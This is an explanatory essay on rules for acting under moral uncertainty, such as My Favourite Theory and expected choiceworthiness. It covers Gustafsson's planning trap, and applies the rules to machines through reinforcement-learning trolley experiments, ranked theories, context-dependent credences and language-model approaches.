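Makins thinks defenders of the analogy have overlooked that, in ordinary decision theory, the stakes come from the agent's own desires. In his version, the agent asks how much it would want an option supposing that a theory were true, then averages the strengths of these desires, weighted by its credence in each theory. An agent can do this even for the Ten Commandments, which assign no numbers. Makins's lottery winner has credences of 0.6 in the family view and 0.4 in the impartial view. She should choose the charity if her preference for it, supposing the impartial view is true, is more than 1.5 times as strong as her preference for her family, supposing the family view is true.

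This still requires comparing desires across suppositions. The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that such comparisons are confused, because a supposition is a standpoint for evaluating things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that Bradley's own example, of someone who wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is rainy, seems to involve this kind of comparison.

Makins's proposal supplies what the analogy lacked, but it also changes the question. He does not require the agent to be fully conscientious, so someone who would care little about a theory's demands even if the theory were true can rationally give it little weight. The other participants in this debate ask only about conscientious agents, whose desires should reflect how much is morally at stake. For those agents, we still need a way to compare the stakes across theories.

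In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) presents impossibility results on which expected choiceworthiness is undefined, given very minimal definitions of a moral theory. If he is right, the analogy fails before the question of exchange rates arises.

### Why Gustafsson changed his mind

In 2022 Gustafsson found a problem for My Favourite Theory that involves no comparison between theories. It uses the payoffs from his up/down case. An agent now has a credence of 0.5 in each of T1 and T2, and knows that a new philosophical argument is about to raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which one. If the argument favours T1, the agent will face a choice in which going up is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2. If it favours T2, going up will be worth 1 on T1 and 5 on T2. Going down is worth 4 on both theories in either case.

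An agent who follows its favourite theory will go up whichever theory the news favours. Suppose T1 is true. The news then favours T1 with probability 0.6 and T2 with probability 0.4. (The agent's credence in T1 after favourable news is 0.6, and T1 and favourable news each have an initial probability of 0.5, so the probability of favourable news given T1 is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.) Always going up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if T2 is true.

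| Plan | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go up whatever the news | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Go up only if the news favours T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Go up only if the news favours T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Always go down | 4 | 4 |

So before the agent hears the news, it is certain that its rule will lead it to follow a plan with a lower expected value than another available plan, whichever theory is true. We compare 3.4 with 4 separately on T1's scale and on T2's, so we never compare one theory's values with the other's. Multiplying all of T1's values by ten would change its figures to 34 and 40 but would not change the result.

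Having the news determine which choice the agent faces may seem contrived, so Gustafsson gives a second version in which an unrelated chance event determines it. In one choice, going up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2. In the other, those values are reversed. Going down is worth 6 on both theories in either choice. Following the favourite theory then has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always going down.

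My Favourite Theory's rivals share the problem because they have no more information to use. When two theories disagree about two options and their stakes can't be compared, an agent can use only the theories' credences, here 0.6 and 0.4. Going up, the option the more credible theory prefers, has a 0.6 chance of being right, so it wins under My Favourite Option. It also wins under the Borda Rule, since each theory gives one point to its preferred option. Variance voting makes the gap between the options the same size on both theories, so the more credible theory wins again. Even Tarsney's coarse-grained rule fails if the two theories belong to different classes.

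The problem is clearest with variance voting. When the news favours T1, the gap between the options is 1 on T1 and 3 on T2, so equalising the gaps makes one unit on T1 worth three on T2. When the news favours T2, the gaps are reversed, and one unit on T1 is worth only a third of a unit on T2. The agent's exchange rate has changed from one choice to the other. An agent who keeps to one rate avoids the problem because it can't go up in both cases. It goes up after news favouring T1 only if a T1 unit is worth at least two T2 units, and after news favouring T2 only if a T1 unit is worth at most half a T2 unit.

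### Sticking to a plan

Even without an exchange rate, an agent could avoid the trap by choosing a plan before the news arrives and sticking to it. If it used the Borda Rule or variance voting to choose among the four plans in the table, it would choose always to go down. Under My Favourite Theory, T1 and T2 are tied at the start, and each permits a single plan, which is to go up only if the news favours that theory. The agent could then follow either of those plans, but not the plan of always going up.

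Gustafsson thinks the drawbacks are too serious. Suppose the agent adopts T1's plan and the news then supports T2. The agent now considers T2 more likely, and T2 favours going up, but the agent must still go down because of a calculation based on credences it no longer has. That means ignoring moral evidence, which a conscientious person would hardly do. It also makes the right choice depend on options that are no longer available, and gives special authority to one moment for no clear reason.

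Measuring variance over all possible options would keep the scale fixed, but on theories such as total utilitarianism, value has no upper or lower limit, so the variance may not exist. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by assigning a weight to each region of the space of options. Gustafsson objects that they have no independent justification for these weights, and that if the weights come from the agent's earliest credences, what the agent should do now again depends on what they believed in the past.

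### An arbitrary rule may still be the best one

These arguments favour maximising expected choiceworthiness, but Gustafsson still considers the rule arbitrary. He grants for the sake of argument that there is a universal scale. Two versions of utilitarianism can then agree about every ranking and every ratio of differences in choiceworthiness, although all the differences are twice as large on the second. MacAskill and colleagues call the second an amplified version of the first. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally well, so we seem to have no basis for deciding how to divide our credence between them.

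In the original up/down case, suppose the agent splits its credence of 0.6 in T1 between T1 and a copy in which the differences in value between the options are three times as large. The agent goes up if more than half of that credence goes to the copy, and down if less than half does. Its choice now depends on an arbitrary division of credence instead of an arbitrary exchange rate.

MacAskill and colleagues had used amplified theories to argue for the universal scale, and they describe a case where there seems to be a reason to prefer one version of a theory over another. Sophie has always believed that her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers, but she becomes convinced that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could conclude that her family matters less than she had thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always did. If she finds it abhorrent to downgrade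 her family, she has some reason to prefer the second, amplified view. This answers Gustafsson's claim that no argument could bear on amplification. But Sophie's reason depends on comparing the new view with one she already held, and it is hard to see how to extend it to two theories with as little in common as utilitarianism and Kantianism.

Gustafsson concludes that the rule "might still be our best approach to moral uncertainty", provided the agent keeps its exchange rates fixed. An arbitrary rate can make the agent choose wrongly when the options are close, but it won't make the agent follow a plan that is worse according to every theory it takes seriously. The only alternative he mentions is that rationality might require certainty about morality, which doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which theory to be certain of.

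## What each rule would make a machine do

A machine that followed one of the three rules would need explicit inputs, although a person can act under moral uncertainty without writing down a credence. The machine's designer would have to list the moral theories to consider and supply the following information about them.

| Rule | Credences | What the theories say |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Which theory has the most | The options the favourite theory permits |
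| My Favourite Option | A number for each theory | The options each theory permits |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | A number for each theory | A score for every option on every theory, all on one scale |

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) suggests that a designer could base the credences on their own beliefs or on a survey of the people with a stake in the system. If the credences are survey shares, My Favourite Theory becomes a plurality vote. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the machine would always follow the 40% theory, which most respondents reject.

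*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) distinguishes two uses for a survey. The designer can treat people's opinions as evidence about which theory is true, or as votes in a search for a fair compromise. The opinions may be poor evidence, since a poll on physics would produce only "folk physics". If they are votes, they don't need to be accurate, but then it is hard to see why the largest minority should get its way every time.

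Designers could also skip the survey and build in the theory they believe. Robinson finds that hardly anyone recommends this, because it is risky and gives designers no principled way to choose the theory. My Favourite Theory provides a way to choose but does not remove the risk. In 2017 Bogosian proposed that we "design machines to be fundamentally uncertain about morality" and let them give some weight to several theories. Robinson thinks this might keep a machine from making extreme decisions, such as filling the world with as many people as possible because total utilitarianism favours it. But a machine that follows one theory is somewhat easier to predict, and a mistake in programming the uncertainty could be catastrophic.

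### A trolley case with numbers

Suppose a runaway trolley will harm five people unless a machine switches it to a side track, where it will harm one. The machine has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory that counts everyone harmed, and 0.4 in a deontological theory that objects only to harm the machine causes. It switches the trolley under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option.

As in Sophie's case, the machine's choice under My Favourite Theory reverses if the designer splits utilitarianism into two theories with a credence of 0.3 each. Deontology then has the highest credence, so the machine lets the trolley hit the five people. Under My Favourite Option, it still switches. Without a principled way to group theories, the designer can change what the machine does under My Favourite Theory even if their confidence that switching is right stays the same.

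A machine that maximises expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem, but its choices depend on the scores each theory gives. Suppose utilitarianism scores each option by the number of people harmed, and deontology gives doing nothing a score of 0. The designer could set deontology's score for switching at −1 or −10.

| Option | Utilitarianism (0.6) | Deontology (0.4) | Weighted sum | Deontology, rescaled | Weighted sum, rescaled |
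|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −10 | −4.6 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

The machine switches in the first version and does nothing in the second, although both versions represent the same deontological view. The two options tie when switching has a deontological score of −6. The machine switches in the first version if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%, and in the second only if it is above 71%. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents with both versions and found that the choice of scale strongly affected the agents' behavior.

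### Letting theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units its scores come in. They tested these methods with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. This early work used very simple environments, in which the agent moved around a small grid containing a trolley, a switch and some people, 1 to 10 of them on the main track. They trained each variant only once, for 10 million steps, with barely tuned settings. In some variants the results never settled, so they picked the plot they judged closest to a stable outcome. The experiments are best read as demonstrations of how a method can go wrong.

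In the first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network and the same budget of votes. At each step, the networks cast votes for or against actions. The votes are weighted by the credence in each theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Training rewards each network for outcomes that score well on its theory.

When an episode contained only one decision, saving votes had no benefit, so each network spent its whole budget on its preferred action. The more credible theory therefore won regardless of how many people were on the track. With two theories, this is the same choice as under My Favourite Theory, although Ecoffet and Lehman do not make the comparison. When two trolley problems in an episode shared one budget, the networks learned to save some votes if the first problem had low stakes, and the number of people then affected the outcome.

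Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another experiment, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley to a track with two people, or do nothing. The scores with five people on the main track are as follows.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Switching is the second-best option under both theories, and not much worse than the best under either. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never switched. It pushed the man if utilitarianism had more credence and did nothing if deontology did. Under variance voting, it switched when the two credences were fairly close. With five people on the track, the two theories' scores happen to have equal variance, so we can average them by credence without rescaling, and switching has the highest average for any credence in utilitarianism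 between 25% and 75%.

A voting method can also bring back the problem of dividing theories. Ecoffet and Lehman considered giving each theory a budget equal to its credence and charging it the square of the number of votes it cast. Deontology, with a credence of 0.4, could then cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes against utilitarianism's √0.6 ≈ 0.77, and the agent would switch in the original trolley case. If the designer split deontology into two theories with a credence of 0.2 each, each could cast √0.2 ≈ 0.45 votes, and their combined 0.89 would beat utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

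Another rule is to draw a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and follow it. This gives every theory influence in proportion to its credence, but it suits a machine that makes many decisions badly. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet forever. If the machine draws a new theory at every step and can always shut down the internet, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps.

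### Normalising across many situations

Variance voting ignores the stakes in a choice between two options if the agent rescales the theories for that choice alone. But in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, agents using variance voting responded to the number of people on the track even when there was only one decision to make. They did so because the researchers averaged each theory's variance over all the situations the agent encountered and used that average to rescale the theory in all of them.

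A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, shows the effect. Utilitarianism's gap between switching and doing nothing is X − 1, where X is the number of people on the main track. If X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) is about 5.2. Deontology's gap is always 1. Equalising the average variances therefore makes 5.2 units of utilitarianism worth one unit of deontology. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the agent switches if 0.6 × (X − 1)/5.2 is greater than 0.4. X must therefore be above about 4.5, so the agent switches to save five people but not four. Changing deontology's value for switching from −1 to −10 makes no difference, because deontology's typical gap grows by the same factor.

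The same method would avoid Gustafsson's 2022 trap, in which an agent goes up no matter which theory the news supports. T1 and T2 have equal variance when averaged over his two choices, so the agent gives a unit of each theory the same weight in both choices and always goes down.

The drawback is that the exchange rate now depends on which situations the agent meets. If X had ranged from 1 to 100 in training, utilitarianism's typical gap would have been about 57, and the same agent would have let the trolley hit up to 39 people. So designers who choose the training cases also choose how to compare the theories, whether they mean to or not. This is a version of Gustafsson's complaint that nothing justifies the weights on different regions of the space of options.

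An agent's choices also affect which situations it faces. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which two theories have equal credence but recommend different first steps. Following either theory takes the agent to a situation with high stakes for that theory. This raises the theory's average variance and shrinks its votes, so the agent follows the other theory the next time, and its policy never settles.

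### The option nobody wants

Real machines usually have some terrible options available. Ecoffet and Lehman tested the effect of such options by adding a "doomsday" action to the original trolley case, with a score of −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. No agent ever chose it, but under variance voting, adding it made agents do nothing in many cases where they would otherwise have switched.

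The doomsday option spreads out utilitarianism's scores far more than deontology's, so rescaling shrinks utilitarianism's difference between harming one person and harming five to almost nothing. If we rescale for this choice alone, with five people on the track, the agent needs a credence of about 89% in utilitarianism to switch. Without the doomsday option, any credence above 50% would be enough.

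Removing options that every theory ranks last would solve this case. But the problem would return if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favoured doomsday. Nash voting was unaffected in the experiment. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and a weighted sum on a fixed scale are unaffected too, because adding an option that every theory ranks last doesn't change how they compare the others.

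Another experiment showed how voting between theories can fail when a plan takes more than one step. To push the large man, the agent first had to lie to a guard. The lie makes no difference under utilitarianism, while under deontology it is wrong, though less wrong than pushing. When trained with Q-learning, a standard method, the agent often lied to the guard and then did not push the man, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Q-learning values each action on the assumption that the best action will follow. The utilitarian network therefore voted strongly for the lie, as if it would also control the next step, and then lost the next vote. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by training each network on the actions that the agent as a whole went on to take. A machine that follows only its most credible theory does not have this problem, since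 the same theory controls both steps.

### Ranking theories instead of weighing them

A designer could also do without credences. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) have the people responsible for a system rank the theories, and each theory overrides those below it. This resembles the final version of Gustafsson and Torpman's rule, in which less credible theories only break ties. The ranking needs no common scale, but when theories share a rank, the machine needs another way to choose between them.

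Kolker and colleagues use a procedure based on hindsight. For each way each plan could turn out, the program checks whether some theory says another plan could have turned out better and also favoured that other plan in advance. If so, this counts against the first plan in proportion to how likely the bad outcome was. The program selects the plan with the least counted against it.

In a test of the method, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and won't get more for 200 minutes. He can wait, or he can take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. In each ten-minute step, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying without insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying if he has taken hers. One theory counts only Hal's well-being, and another counts only Carla's.

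| Ranking | Plan selected | Hal's expected score | Carla's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's theory first | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 |
| Carla's theory first | Wait | −10.21 | 0 |
| Equal rank | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 |

Stealing improves Hal's score by 1.28 and lowers Carla's by 1.10, so the stakes are nearly equal here. But if Carla's theory ranks first, Hal would have to wait even if the insulin were certain to save him and taking it exposed her to only a tiny risk. This is a stronger form of the usual objection to My Favourite Theory, because a change in credence could alter the result only if it changed the ranking.

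The procedure for ties also ignores how much better an alternative was, so a slightly better one counts against a plan as much as a far better one. When Kolker and colleagues added an absolute ban on stealing at the same rank as the other two theories, the total against stealing rose from 0.109 to 0.237, but Hal still stole the insulin.

### When credences depend on the action

So far, each theory has had the same credence whichever option the machine is considering. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Both rooms are on fire, and the robot can deal with only one. Utilitarianism favours saving the insulin, while deontology, here a rule to help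 anyone in immediate danger, favours saving the patient.

The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot's small computer can't predict reliably, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the robot's credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it evaluates the left room. This gives 0.06 against 0.4, or 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology when rescaled to sum to 1. For the right room, where the robot can easily foresee the consequences, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

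It is no longer clear what My Favourite Theory requires. Deontology is the favourite theory for the left room and favours going right, while utilitarianism is the favourite for the right room and favours going left. Szabo and Modgil do not discuss this problem, but a designer using the rule would have to solve it. The robot would go left if it used its original credences, but right if it averaged its credences over the two rooms, because utilitarianism would then get only about 0.37.

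Maximising expected choiceworthiness still gives an answer, but it can reject an option that every theory favours. In a second example, the robot's two theories are both forms of utilitarianism. Under one, the robot judges each act by its consequences. Under the other, it follows a rule if there is one and otherwise calculates consequences. Both theories favour the left room by exactly one unit.

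| Theory | Credence for left room | Score for left room | Credence for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, against both theories. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules for combining theories can produce this result, and they do not consider it a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in four of the six largest departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

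The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. With any single set of credences, the left room scores one unit higher. The right room wins only because the robot gives more weight to the higher-scoring theory when it evaluates that room. The result also depends on where each theory sets its zero point. If we add 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, which leaves an interval-scale theory unchanged, the totals become 8.2 for the left room and 3.91 for the right, and the robot goes left. If the credences were the same for both rooms, adding a constant would not change which room scores higher.

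The robot's uncertainty about the blockade also seems to be factual. It could keep its credence in utilitarianism at 0.6 and assign a probability to the blockade ending soon. The insulin would then have a lower expected value, and no unanimous verdict would be at risk.

### Language models

Developers of current language models describe the behaviour they want in prose and do not supply a table of credences. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic does not commit its Claude models to one moral theory and asks them to keep calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions. In a summary of that document, *Claude’s new constitution*, it asks for nuanced reasoning in weighing the values at stake. This approach is closer to hedging than to My Favourite Theory, but it leaves the model to decide how to weigh those values.

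In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI instead says it wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of its published specification and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose its own rule. Its prompt lists 37 considerations for moral reasoning and instructs the model to select those most relevant to the case. One is to pick the most defensible framework and reason only within it, which is in effect My Favourite Theory. Another is to assign credibility to competing theories and choose the most probable answer, much like My Favourite Option. Others include maximising expected value, comparing several frameworks, and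 avoiding the worst outcome. Because the model chooses afresh each time, it may follow one theory in one case and hedge in the next, so even a rule that is consistent over a series of choices would not make the model consistent.

A model may also select a method without using it. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, a small model had to judge whether punishing a fire chief for taking wood was acceptable to someone who valued both ethical conduct in public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes. The model selected ten considerations, including the comparison of several frameworks, but its reasoning explicitly mentioned only two, both about upholding ethical standards. It answered yes, when the correct answer was that the case was ambiguous. Prompting alone raised the average score of one of the three models tested and lowered the scores of the other two. After further training on examples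 of their own reasoning that had led to correct answers, all three scored above their original averages.
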